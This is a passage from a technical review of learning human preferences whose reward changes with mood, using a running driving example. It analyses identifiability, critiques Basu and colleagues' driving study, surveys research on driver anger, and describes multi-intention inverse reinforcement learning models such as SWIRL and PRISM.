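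G can also determine which label belongs to which mode. If the designer specifies that mode 1 lasts longer than mode 2, swapping the labels changes the predictions, so an ordering rule might exclude the true parameters. The same problem can arise with the band matrix for defensive, neutral and offensive modes. The rule requires the neutral mode's first entry to lie between those of the other two modes, which may not be true of a real driver.

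### Similar modes hide the transitions

Suppose that the robot knows the driver's reward weights and only has to learn α. Let g be the probability that she is in mode 1, and let P₁ and P₂ be her probabilities of giving a particular answer in each mode. The probability of that answer is:

L = g·P₁ + (1 − g)·P₂, where g = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·φ))

Only g depends on α. The slope of g with respect to α·φ is g(1 − g), so by the chain rule:

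∂L/∂α = g(1 − g)(P₁ − P₂)φ

The slope measures how much the probability of her answer changes when α changes slightly. If the slope is zero, the answer gives the robot no reason to adjust α.

The factor P₁ − P₂ approaches zero as the two reward functions become more alike. If they are identical, every α fits equally well, and the robot's belief about α stays at its prior however many questions the user answers. Basu and colleagues found that real users' two sets of learned weights were nearly the same, and they describe α as "relatively unimportant" in that case. It is also close to unlearnable, so an estimate of α from such a user is weak evidence of what upsets her.

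The factor can vanish for a single question even when the modes differ. Suppose one clip scores one unit higher than the other on speed and one unit lower on closeness to other cars. Its reward is 1.2 points higher in either mode, so the driver picks it 77% of the time whether she is calm or rushed, and the robot can't learn anything about her mood from the answer.

The factor g(1 − g) is largest when she is equally likely to be in either mode and shrinks towards zero as one mode becomes certain. So an event that makes almost anyone furious shows that α·φ is strongly negative, but not how strongly.

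The information in an answer grows with the square of the slope, so the robot needs many more answers as the modes become more similar. The table shows how many answers after smooth stretches it would need to estimate α·φ, whose true value is 1.2, with a standard error of 0.5. With that precision, the robot could usually tell that smooth roads tend to leave her calm, but the probability that they do could still be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.90.

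| Chance of overtaking when calm | When rushed | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.99 | about 33 |
| 0.39 | 0.74 | about 255 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | about 3,200 |
| 0.495 | 0.505 | about 320,000 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume the reward weights are known. Even in the running example (second row), an answer gives only about 9% as much information about α as observing her mode would. Asking her whether she feels rushed might be quicker, although the model's modes are sets of weights and might not match any mood she would recognise.

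### What comparisons reveal about a plain mixture

For years, researchers have studied the identifiability of plain mixtures, the special case where α is zero, mostly in work on customers or voters.

*Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018) considers two softmax choice models with equal shares. It shows that choices from sets of two and sets of three together are enough to recover both models, but choices between two options alone are not. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) considers unequal shares. Basu and colleagues took the first result to mean that pairwise comparisons can teach a robot only a single reward function, and cited this as a reason to model the transitions.

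That reading now looks too pessimistic. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairwise comparisons alone generically identify a mixture of two softmax models if there are at least five items. "Generically" means that counterexamples can exist but form a set of measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would fall in that set with probability zero.

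Four items would be too few because they give fewer equations than unknowns. Only relative scores matter, so each of the two softmax models has three unknowns, and the shares add one more, for a total of seven. Four items form only six pairs, which give six known probabilities. With five items there are nine unknowns and ten probabilities. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues turn the equations into polynomials and use algebraic geometry to count the solutions. They show that if one suitable numerical example has exactly two solutions, almost all parameter values do, and they check such an example by computer. The two solutions are the same mixture with its labels swapped.

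The theorem does not settle the case most relevant here, mixtures with exactly equal shares. It treats the shares as unknown and allows exceptions of measure zero. Equal-share mixtures also form a set of measure zero, so the exceptions could in principle include all of them. Zhang and colleagues also prove a version for known shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and say that the same procedure can check other values.

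Rankings give more information than separate comparisons. Zhao and colleagues study mixtures of the ranking model that Bıyık uses. They prove that k reward functions are not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer items. For m items, where m is at least six, they also prove generic identifiability whenever:

k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down. With six items, the right-hand side is 2! = 2, so six-item rankings are enough for two modes. Bıyık's simulated experts ranked six trajectories at a time, which meets this condition. Zhao and colleagues prove separately that the minimum for two modes is four items. For three modes, the general bound requires eight.

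These limits can undermine published conclusions. Zhao and colleagues point to an analysis that fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election. Five candidates are too few to identify four blocs, so a different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well.

The designer doesn't have to ask for full rankings. According to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), a person's top three choices from at least four items would also identify two components, as would single choices from sets of two, three and four. This suggests offering more than two clips at some steps of a chain, which Bıyık's version of the hierarchical query allows.

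All of these theorems assume that the robot knows the probability of every answer exactly. In practice, pairwise comparisons can provide very little evidence of a second mode. In the earlier example where hanging well back was a third option, the two-mode model and a single reward gave probabilities for one question that differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Detecting this difference with 80% probability would take about 160,000 answers to that question, even if the robot already knew the other two probabilities exactly.

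### What the preceding trajectory adds

Recording what came before each question can show that something about the past affects her answers, but not immediately how much of the difference comes from her moods and how much from what she does while in those moods.

Suppose the robot knows that a driver overtakes after 70% of cut-ins and 47% of smooth stretches. These figures fit the driver in the running example, whose α is (1.2, −1.2). They also fit a driver whose two modes are further apart and who switches between them less readily, with an α of about (0.70, −0.79).

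| | Running example | Alternative driver |
|---|---|---|
| Overtakes when calm | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Overtakes when rushed | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Rushed after a cut-in | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Rushed after a smooth stretch | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Overtakes after a cut-in | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Overtakes after a smooth stretch | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Overtakes after her car has just overtaken, features (2.0, 1.5) | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Overtakes after a fast, empty road, features (4.0, 0) | 0.39 | 0.33 |
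| Overtakes after standing still, hemmed in, features (0, 4.0) | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Asking about a second pair of clips is not enough on its own, because that pair adds two more unknown choice probabilities. More questions eventually help because the reward is linear. With two features, the answers to two suitable questions determine the weights, and the answer to a third tests them.

Adding preceding trajectories also helps, but some help far more than others. The two drivers differ by about one percentage point after her own car has just overtaken, and it would take about 23,000 answers to tell them apart. After a fast, empty road, they differ by six points, and about 450 answers would be enough. The empty road makes her calm almost every time, so her answers nearly show what she does when calm.

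This suggests an informal argument that the two-mode model is identifiable when α is not zero, the two rewards differ and G is uniform. If the robot could make the preceding trajectory as extreme as it liked, it could put her in either mode almost at will and learn each reward function by the standard method. It could then learn α from milder trajectories. But the features of real traffic have limits, and no robot should stage the events most likely to enrage a driver. A simulator can stage them, but this helps only if people react to them there.

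This argument is not a proof. Basu and colleagues say that learning the transitions relaxes the mixture problem, and they show in simulation that their method can learn two modes, but they leave theoretical guarantees to further research. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues came three years later, but it covers mixtures of independent comparisons, with no preceding trajectory and no transitions. It also gives every item its own free score, whereas reward dynamics computes the scores of all trajectories from a few features. That extra structure should make identification easier.

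### Other reasons for a changed answer

So far we have assumed that the driver really has two modes. But a person's answers can also change while her reward function stays the same. In that case, even unlimited data would give the robot a precise estimate of the wrong model.

She may still be learning the task. Someone new to a simulator might yield at first because she misjudges how quickly the car accelerates, then choose to overtake once she has seen it pull away. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who were still learning as they gave demonstrations on a five-by-five grid. The reward function was one of 25 possibilities, so the observer started with a 4% belief in the true one. After 181 demonstrations, an observer who assumed that the person's behaviour was not changing still had a belief only slightly above 4%.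 An observer who modelled the learning, but with a wrong setting for how the person learned, usually did much better. In one case, its belief in the true reward was at least 20% across most of the settings tested.

Giles and Chan also describe a learner who is easy to mistake for a person with changing preferences. She chooses between two actions, one that usually yields an apple and one that usually yields a banana. In the extreme case, the outcome is pure chance. A person who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she prefers. A person who is still learning repeats an action after getting the fruit she likes and switches after getting the other. Her next choice depends on what just happened, as in reward dynamics, but her taste in fruit never changes.

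The difference shows up over time, since learning usually stabilises and moods come and go. In the simulations, wrongly assuming that behaviour doesn't change did the most damage in the earliest demonstrations. Giles and Chan take this as support for letting people practise before data collection begins.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) works out what an observer can recover in theory from two kinds of learner, each with a fixed reward. The first is a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero. An observer can do nearly as well as she does by copying her previous action. But no method can guarantee recovering the rest of her reward function, because she may settle on the best option without showing how much worse the others are. The second learner follows a softmax choice model based on her current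 estimate of the rewards, and that estimate converges to the truth. She still chooses worse options occasionally, and how often she chooses them depends on how much worse they are. An observer can therefore recover the reward function by averaging her choices over time.

Averaging works for this learner because her early mistakes become a negligible share of the data. It would fail for the driver, whose answers keep alternating between calm and rushed. A designer who mistakes these changes in mood for learning will wait for the driver's preferences to settle, but they never will.

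The driver may also express the same reward differently. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the exact scoring of a delivery game, in which each move subtracts a point, each coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50. People then compared short paths. One path might score more points by its end while another shows better decisions, so people could reasonably interpret "which is better" in two ways.

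In one experiment, 39 people saw each path's points, 43 saw how far its decisions fell short of the best possible play, and 42 saw neither. Although nobody told them to use the numbers, both displays moved people's choices significantly towards the measure shown. Training people to judge by one of the measures also moved their choices towards it, with ten people in each group. When the researchers gave the same training but then switched to a different game, only the training on points carried over. They suspect that the other training had tired people out. Changing the wording of the question helped in some settings but not in others.

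The experiments show that people can answer differently while the scoring stays fixed, although the participants had been taught the scoring system and none of the experiments concerned mood. Something similar could happen in a chain of questions about driving. After watching another car cut in, a person may switch from judging how pleasant the ride looks to judging whether the user's car made the right decision. A two-mode model could fit this shift well, but it would be wrong to interpret the shift as a change in what she wants.

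Finally, she may care about something that the features leave out, like the wine glass in the robot-arm study. Chained questions add to this risk because each pair of options continues the previous clip. After a cut-in, the car in front has just driven dangerously, so a driver with a single fixed reward might overtake to get away from it. If that motive adds 0.99 to the score of overtaking, it raises her chance of overtaking from 47% to 70%, the same increase as the change of mood produces.

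### A design that could separate the explanations

A researcher could ask people to compare the same two clips repeatedly, each time after a randomly chosen event. Participants first practise until their answers stop drifting. Before each comparison, they then watch either another car cutting in or a smooth stretch of driving. Both events have to end in the same scene, with the car that cut in gone, so that the options are identical. The researcher also randomises the wording of the question, asking either which ride the person would want right now or which car drove better.

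| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Her reward changes with her mood | The last event affects her answer throughout the session, and the effect reverses when the event changes |
| She is learning the task | Her answers change early on and then settle, and the effect of the last event fades with practice |
| She reads the question differently | The effect of the last event depends heavily on the wording |
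| The model lacks a feature of the current scene | The effect disappears once both events end in the same scene |

An effect that depends on the question's wording doesn't rule out a change of reward, because a rushed person asked which car drove better might set her mood aside. The design also can't distinguish a change of mode from a fixed reward that takes past events as an input, since both predict that the last event will affect answers even when the scene is identical.

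The researcher could add a third event, a gradual approach to a slow lorry, which the current features don't distinguish from the cut-in. If people answer differently after the lorry than after the cut-in, the mode-utility is missing something, perhaps blame.

Detecting the basic effect of the last event would take about 130 answers. Showing that the effect fades with practice would take about 540, even if it disappeared completely, because the researcher would have to compare the difference early in the session with the difference later. Nobody will answer the same question sincerely 540 times, and after a few repetitions people may just remember what they said before. The researcher could instead use many similar pairs of clips, or ask many people once or twice each. Asking many people would show whether recent events change answers on average, but a robot couldn't learn the α of any particular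 driver from the results.

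## The driving simulations and the study with ten people

Basu and colleagues tested their method on simulated drivers and then on ten people. They programmed the simulated drivers to have two modes, so the simulations can show only whether the method finds modes that exist. Only the study with people could show whether real drivers have such modes.

### How the simulations measure success

The simulated drivers judge trajectories by five features: speed (measured as the deviation from the maximum allowed), alignment with the road, and closeness to the lane centres, the edges of the road and other cars. Each chained question involves the user's car and one other car. The method has to learn the reward weights w_1 and w_2 and the transition weights α, each a vector of five numbers.

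Basu and colleagues score each vector separately by its alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the learned vector and the true one:

alignment = E[v̂·v* / (‖v̂‖ ‖v*‖)]

Here v* is the true vector, v̂ is a sample from the robot's belief, and the average runs over the samples. An alignment of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and random guesses have an average alignment of 0.

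Alignment does not depend on length. This matters most for α, whose length determines how strongly events affect the driver. In the running example, α is (1.2, −1.2). An estimate of (0.6, −0.6) would have a perfect alignment of 1, but it would give the driver a 0.75 chance of being rushed after the cut-in instead of 0.90.

A high alignment also doesn't prove that the method has found two different modes, because a single fixed reward can align well with both. In the running example, the best fixed reward, (0.6, −0.55), has an alignment of 0.87 with the calm weights and 0.91 with the rushed ones. This is harder to achieve when the true modes are further apart. If they are at right angles, no single vector can score above 0.71 on both.

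### Four tests on simulated drivers

The first test did not simulate driving. The software generated random feature vectors, including ones that no car could produce, and chose the questions at random. The five simulated users had true weights drawn from a normal distribution. They were "oracles", who always entered the more likely mode and picked the option with the higher reward. Over 600 chains, or 1,200 answers, all three learned vectors converged towards the true ones.

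Oracles are much easier to learn from than people. An oracle version of the driver in the running example would overtake after every cut-in and yield after every smooth stretch, so a handful of answers would be enough to learn the pattern. Learning it from the original driver would take about 130 answers.

The second test compared active selection by volume removal with random selection on the database of 10,000 driving chains, again with five oracles. Active selection sped up the learning of w_2. Basu and colleagues conclude that it learns reward dynamics faster, but this somewhat overstates the result, because they report a gain for only one of the three vectors and no significance test. The test also doesn't show whether active selection helps with people who answer inconsistently.

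In the third test, five noisy users answered according to the model's own probabilities. The method still learned all three vectors, but the plot of the results runs to 2,000 chains, which would take a person more than eight hours to answer at 15 seconds each. The transition weights α converged most slowly, as one would expect, because an answer gives information about them only to the extent that the two modes would lead to different answers.

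The fourth test varied how often the simulated users were in each mode, while the learner kept its uniform prior. The method learned both reward functions, and it learned faster about the mode the user was in more often. Basu and colleagues describe a user who spends 80% of the time in one mode, but the probabilities marked on their plot run only from 0.39 to 0.60. A more lopsided case would be harder and probably more realistic. If a driver is rushed 5% of the time, only about five of her first 100 answers will come from the rushed mode, and the robot needs those answers to learn what she wants when rushed.

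These simulated users all follow the model that the tests are meant to support. They score trajectories by weighted sums, change mode according to the last clip and ignore everything before it. The results are a useful check on the software, because the belief can have several peaks and the random walk could have got stuck on the wrong one. But the tests can't show what the method would do with a driver whose anger builds up over ten minutes. The researchers could have simulated such a driver to see how well the two-mode model predicted her choices.

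Bıyık includes the same experiments in his thesis, so they are not a replication. He renames the measure and the hypotheses, but the main difference is his conclusion about the study with people.

### Ten people rate a ride

One hypothesis of that study was that the learned weights would represent how participants wanted a car to drive. The other was that some people change their preferences depending on how the other cars behave.

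Basu and colleagues first learned a general set of reward dynamics from 50 chains. When learning from each participant, they started from the resulting belief instead of a uniform one, so that the robot would begin with a reasonable idea of legal driving. They do not say who answered the 50 chains, or how many more each participant answered.

To test the learned weights, they showed each participant a demonstration intended to set the initial mode, followed by five possible continuations. The software had optimised each continuation for a different reward function:

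- the learned weights for mode 1
- the learned weights for mode 2
- a perturbed version of each of these, with random noise whose standard deviation was half the length of the learned vector (two continuations)
- a random vector, made by adding noise four times as large to one of the learned vectors

Participants rated each continuation on a seven-point scale by how much they agreed with the statement "I would like to ride this car." The same demonstration appeared in several questions, in random order.

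Participants rated the two learned reward functions highest, the perturbed versions lower and the random vector lowest. The advantage of the learned weights was statistically significant. Participants generally wanted speed and disliked being close to other cars, but they differed more in how much they cared about the lane centre and the edges of the road.

This supports the first hypothesis, though the method was compared with weak alternatives. With five features, the smaller noise typically rotates a weight vector by about 45 degrees. Basu and colleagues constrained the perturbed weights for staying on the road and avoiding collisions, but they mention no such constraint for the random vector, so its car may leave the road and would then be easy to outperform. The ratings therefore show that the method learned something about what people like, but a fixed reward could have done that too.

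The evidence for the second hypothesis was weaker. Participants sometimes preferred the continuation for mode 1 and sometimes the one for mode 2, but their ratings did not depend significantly on the mode. Some variation of this kind would appear even if people rated the two at random, so the ratings would support the model only if they changed with the demonstration.

Bıyık's thesis calls the results "inconclusive" on this point, whereas the 2019 paper's summary claims that the simulations and the user study together demonstrate efficient learning of dynamic preferences. The thesis has the better description, because the study did not find that preferences change with other drivers' behaviour but was too weak a test to rule that out.

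### Why the two modes came out alike

Each participant's two learned reward functions were nearly the same. Basu and colleagues measured the difference by applying both to the average features of the trajectories in the database. The two average rewards differed by 6% to 12%, depending on the participant.

That percentage means little on its own, because it depends on where the designer puts the zero of each feature. Suppose the designer shifts the scales in the running example so that speed averages 10 and closeness averages −8. The driver's choices within each mode stay the same, because they depend only on differences between options. Her average reward becomes 10.2 when calm and 11.4 when rushed, a difference of 12%, although she overtakes 39% of the time in one mode and 74% in the other. Each participant's two sets of weights had similar directions, which is better evidence that the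 modes were alike.

One of the two explanations Basu and colleagues offer is that only a tiny part of the space of possible reward functions produces legal driving. Their questions mostly helped the robot find that part, and it would have needed many more to separate two modes within it.

This is plausible, since the 50 shared chains contain 100 answers, while the noisy simulated users answered up to 2,000 chains. Starting everyone from the same belief may have made the problem worse, because a participant whose modes really differed would have had to give enough answers to distinguish them. Differences within legal driving may still matter, though, because calm and rushed drivers can both drive legally, and a passenger would notice whether the car overtakes or waits.

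The ordering rule for the modes could also have contributed, since it can make different modes look alike when the first entry of α is close to zero. Basu and colleagues do not mention checking for this.

Their other explanation is that the simulator may not have been realistic enough to cause anger or frustration. This is doubtful as a general claim about simulators. In *The Slow And The Furious*, a simulation of driving in slow traffic made 112 students angry and stressed. But the traffic was holding these students up, whereas Basu and colleagues' participants watched a car in a clip and had nowhere to get to. That difference probably matters more than the quality of the graphics.

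### The missing comparison with a fixed reward

The paper's central claim is that reward dynamics match people's preferences more accurately than a fixed reward does. Neither the simulations nor the user study tests this, because Basu and colleagues never fit a fixed reward to the same answers. Since the participants' two modes were so similar, a fixed reward would probably have received about the same ratings.

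The obvious test, fitting both models to one set of answers and comparing their log loss on another, would need more data than the 50 shared chains provide. As a rough rule, each extra number that a model estimates from n answers adds 1/(2n) nats to its average loss on new answers, because the estimate partly fits noise. The two-mode model has ten extra numbers, which add about 5/n nats to its loss. In the running example, its advantage is only about 0.028 nats per answer, so it would start to predict better than the fixed reward after roughly 180 answers. After 100 answers, the fixed reward would still predict better, even though the driver has two modes. With the more consistent driver, whose answers give the two-mode model an advantage of 0.20 nats, about 25 answers would be enough.

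Bıyık reports such a comparison for his mixture model, using rankings from his two user studies. He learned from the rankings for 15 randomly chosen questions and predicted the rankings for ten others. The table gives the average log-likelihood of a ranking, where higher is better.

| Task | One reward | Mixture of two | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar landing | −8.23 | −5.91 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Banana shelving | −5.21 | −4.70 | 0.11 |

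In lunar landing, the single reward did worse than guessing. Six trajectories have 720 possible orders, and treating them all as equally likely would score −6.58, assuming natural logarithms. Bıyık obtained the single reward by adding up the features of each ranking's top trajectory and rescaling the result, rather than fitting it to the full rankings, so the large gap in scores exaggerates the benefit of a second reward function. The participants were also following two different instructions, which guaranteed that there were two sets of preferences to find.

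### Do people change after an event?

Research on driver anger supports the model's premise better than the ten-person study does. In one experiment, 96 people drove twice through a simulated town, and half spent the first drive stuck behind slow traffic. That half became angrier than the others, and in the second drive they approached hazards less cautiously and attempted more dangerous overtaking, even though the events were new. *Influence of traffic congestion on driver behavior in post-congestion driving* (2020) also reports more aggressive driving after congestion ended.

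The 96-driver experiment fits poorly with the version of the model that Basu and colleagues implemented. Both groups faced the same kind of traffic in the second drive, so under a uniform G they should soon have driven alike. But the effect of the first drive lasted longer than one trajectory.

Anger can have this effect even when traffic didn't cause it. In *Situational (state) anger and driving*, 15 people drove a simulator twice, once after recalling something that had made them angry and once after recalling something neutral. They crossed more yellow lights when angry, but handled emergencies equally well. Stephens and Groeger, in *Do emotional appraisals of traffic situations influence driver behaviour?*, found that behaviour in a simulator varied with drivers' emotions in the situation but had few links to how angry or anxious they generally were. This fits the idea that each person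 moves between modes better than the idea that some people are calm and others are angry.

All four studies measured how people drove, which may differ from how they want a robot to drive them. Someone who runs a yellow light when angry might still be alarmed if her car did the same.

Recent studies of traffic with automated vehicles show that a change in behaviour can easily look like a change in preference. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people drive a simulated motorway on which the share of automated trucks varied from 20% to 80%. As the share rose, the proportion of following time that drivers spent at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. Drivers always left longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and the proportion of following time they spent behind a truck rose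 from 8% to 48%. Their gaps behind each type of vehicle did not change, so a fixed reward with a feature for the type of vehicle ahead could explain the whole effect. A learner without that feature might wrongly infer a cautious mode.

The evidence on whether people treat automated cars differently is mixed. Participants in *In the driver's mind* (2024) overtook in the same way whether or not the oncoming car was automated. That paper also reviews earlier experiments, in which drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of automated cars only if the researchers had told them how those cars behave. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), which uses data from real roads, the gap was under 10 metres in 68.0% of 706 cut-ins in front of automated cars and 51.8% of 3,172 cut-ins in front of human drivers. The automated cars kept longer following distances, which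 may have made room for these manoeuvres, so the difference may not reflect the other drivers' preferences.

A driver's caution can also make a fixed preference look like a mood. In the merging experiment of *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), one participant said they tended to overtake a car they expected to behave dangerously, so that its speed changes no longer mattered. A two-mode model could classify this as a switch to the rushed mode, but it is a sensible precaution for someone whose preferences never change.

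People's feelings when using an assistive robot depend on what it has done before. In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) had 41 people fetch items from a robotic hospital cart. The researchers led participants to believe the cart worked by itself, but a nearby operator controlled it. Most participants experienced four kinds of scripted failure and one success, in random order. As the failures accumulated, confusion fell and frustration rose. When asked how they would have liked the robot to recover, participants strongly favoured spoken responses over lights or other signals. But they answered after the whole session, so their answers can't show whether their wishes changed as they became frustrated.

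*Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) describes people reacting to a coffee robot simply because it had worked. About 43% of those who used it more than once noticed that an earlier error had not recurred, and one remarked, "oh it worked this time". Judging by the percentages, the group seems to have been small, perhaps seven or 14 people, and the observation is about their reactions, not their preferences.

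None of these experiments had people choose between the same two options after different events, which would be the most direct test. Evidence may be easier to get from personalised driving systems. The system in *Drive My Way* (2026) learns a user's long-term preferences but relies on instructions for the style of the moment, such as to drive conservatively or aggressively. If people used such a system on real roads, researchers could check whether they ask for aggressive driving more often in the minutes after another car cuts in.

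## Transitions that depend on a longer history

In the experiment with 96 drivers, the effect of slow traffic carried over into the next drive. Basu and colleagues' implementation cannot reproduce this carry-over. A sticky G makes moods last longer, but it cannot represent a mood that is building up.

Suppose the driver lets the first three cut-ins pass and loses her temper at the fourth. Under the sticky G of the running example, a calm driver becomes rushed with probability 0.68 at every cut-in, because the model includes nothing about her past except her current mode. Her chance of becoming rushed could instead depend on c, the number of cut-ins since she last changed mode. If it were the smaller of 0.15c and 0.9, she would switch after 2.9 cut-ins on average, and the best-fitting constant probability in a model without the count would be 0.34.

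| Cut-in | Chance that she switches now, with the count | With the best constant | Chance that she has switched by now, with the count | With the best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Fourth | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Fifth | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The constant is more than twice the correct figure at the first cut-in and less than half of it at the fifth. A designer could work around this by including the count in the modes. Six copies of the calm mode with the same reward weights would be enough, one each for a driver who has put up with zero, one, two, three, four, or at least five cut-ins. But the designer would have to know in advance which events to count and how high to count.

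Most models that use more of the past come from research on animals. Animals cannot report which of two clips they prefer, so these models apply inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of their behaviour. The models differ mainly in what determines a change of mode.

### A Markov chain over intentions

In the simplest of these methods, the probability of the next mode depends only on the current one. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) calls this method hierarchical inverse Q-learning and the modes "intentions". Each intention has its own reward function, and a matrix Λ gives the probability of moving from one intention to another at each step.

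Λ resembles the transition prior G, but the method learns Λ from the data. The model has no counterpart of β, so no event can make a switch more likely. Basu and colleagues' implementation instead learns β and uses a uniform G.

Demonstrators also look ahead, so the softmax applies to long-run values instead of immediate rewards. The value of action a in state s under mode m is:

Q_m(s, a) = r_m(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s' | s, a) · max Q_m(s', a')

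The sum is over possible next states s', the maximum is over next actions a', and γ is the discount factor. In mode m, the demonstrator chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q_m).

Neither the modes nor the rewards are known, but each would be fairly easy to estimate given the other. Expectation-maximisation starts from a guess and alternates between two steps.

In the expectation step, the algorithm treats its current rewards and Λ as correct and computes the probability of each mode at every moment of the recording. It uses later actions as well as earlier ones, because a mouse that reaches a water port ten steps later was probably already looking for water.

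In the maximisation step, the algorithm treats those probabilities as correct and re-estimates everything else. Each new entry of Λ is the expected number of changes from one mode to another, divided by the expected number of steps that started in the first mode. If a driver was calm for an expected 40 steps and became rushed after an expected 6 of them, the new estimate is 0.15. The algorithm then solves a separate inverse reinforcement learning problem for each mode, sampling each step according to its probability of belonging to that mode.

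Zhu and colleagues solve these problems in closed form. Under a softmax, someone who overtakes 80% of the time and yields 20% values overtaking more than yielding by ln 4, or about 1.39. Subtracting the difference in discounted future value leaves the difference in immediate reward. Doing this for every pair of actions in a state gives a set of linear equations.

The two steps repeat until the estimates settle. Exact expectation-maximisation never lowers the likelihood of the data, but it can stop at a local optimum. It also returns a single estimate, whereas Basu and colleagues' sampler returns a probability distribution over possible values, which a robot needs to choose informative questions.

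Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that walks across a five-by-five grid towards a far corner. Whenever the agent hits a barrier, it has a 30% chance of changing its policy, for instance by heading back to the start. The method predicted the agent's moves better than an earlier approach in which rewards change smoothly. It also did better on recordings of real mice. Zhu and colleagues conclude that intentions change in steps. But part of the advantage must have another source, because in the grid their method was already ahead when both approaches had only one intention and neither could represent a change. They suggest that their method was better at solving for the reward.

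Animals' objectives may well change both suddenly and gradually. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that allows for both kinds of change. Mice catching crickets switched between a small set of objectives, while the rewards of mice learning a labyrinth changed as they learned.

### Switches that depend on the current state

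Λ has an obvious gap in the grid experiment. The barriers cause most of the switches, but Λ gives the same probability of switching at every step, whether or not the agent has just hit one. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, fill this gap with a model called SWIRL, in which the next mode depends on the current mode and the current state:

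P(m → m' | s)

In SWIRL, a mouse that has just drunk and is still beside the water port can be likely to start looking for something else. This is close to Basu and colleagues' full transition formula, which combines the current mode with the last trajectory, but SWIRL learns the whole dependence, so the designer does not have to supply G.

In SWIRL, the reward within each mode can depend on the last L states, so a mouse can value the water port differently depending on where it came from. This resembles the fixed reward with a longer input, except that each mode has its own version. The transitions still have only one step of memory, so SWIRL cannot count cut-ins either, unless the count is part of the state.

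Ke and colleagues represent the window by treating each sequence of L states as a single larger state. In their main test, a labyrinth with 127 nodes, two-node sequences give 127², or 16,129, combined states. Three-node sequences give about two million and four-node sequences about 260 million. In practice the growth was milder, probably because a mouse can only walk to a neighbouring node, which makes most sequences impossible. A four-node window took two to three hours to fit, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for a two-node window on a different processor. For a car, whose speeds and distances are continuous, a table of past states would be unworkable without some coarse grouping.

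In the labyrinth experiment, ten thirsty mice explored in the dark for seven hours. A port at one end node supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. From 238 recordings of 500 steps each, SWIRL found three modes, which the researchers named water, home and explore. In the explore mode, a mouse already at the port valued leaving at 1.0 and staying at 0.4, which makes sense when the port has just stopped supplying water. Letting the transitions depend on the state improved predictions on held-out recordings, as did letting the rewards depend on the previous state. Windows of three and four nodes improved the predictions further.

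More memory did not always help, though. In recordings of mice wandering in an empty arena, state-dependent transitions improved the predictions, but a two-state window for the rewards made them worse. Ke and colleagues suspect this happened because their preprocessing merged repeated behaviours, which made the time between successive states irregular. A designer who cuts a drive into trajectories of uneven length could run into the same problem.

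### A network that reads the whole past

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM; Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the fixed window with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a list of numbers summarising the steps so far. Training determines what goes into the summary, so nobody has to program the network to count barriers.

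At step i the network outputs a probability f_m(i) for each mode m, based on everything up to that point. PRISM combines this with how well each mode explains the demonstrator's action:

w_m(i) = f_m(i) · π_m(aᵢ | sᵢ) / Σ f_m'(i) · π_m'(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here π_m is the softmax policy for mode m, and the sum runs over all modes m'. The calculation is the same one that raised the probability that the driver was rushed from 0.90 to 0.94 when she overtook, except that a network replaces the mode-utility.

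These probabilities are the expectation step. In the maximisation step, PRISM solves for each mode's reward with the closed-form method, weighting each step by w_m(i), and trains the network to minimise:

−Σᵢ Σ_m w_m(i) · log f_m(i) + λ₁ · Σᵢ Σ_m w_m(i) · |f_m(i) − f_m(i−1)| + λ₂ · Σᵢ KL(f(i−1) ‖ f(i))

The first term rewards the network for giving high probability to the modes that best explain the actions. The other two penalise changes in the network's output from one step to the next. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Sheng and colleagues use both penalties for the labyrinth and set them to zero elsewhere.

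Given the network's outputs, the probabilities at different steps are independent, like the answers in the factorised likelihood for chained questions. The expectation step therefore needs no backward pass, but a later action no longer helps to interpret an earlier one. The time saved varies. The expectation step takes 0.03 of the 1.92 seconds per round in the labyrinth, but about half of each round on a larger robot dataset.

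### How well the longer memory worked

The first test of PRISM uses the rule from the start of this section. An agent on a five-by-five grid either heads for a goal corner or gives up and returns to the start. A hidden frustration counter, c, rises each time the agent hits a barrier and resets to zero when the agent switches between these two aims. The probability of a switch is the smaller of 0.15c and 0.9.

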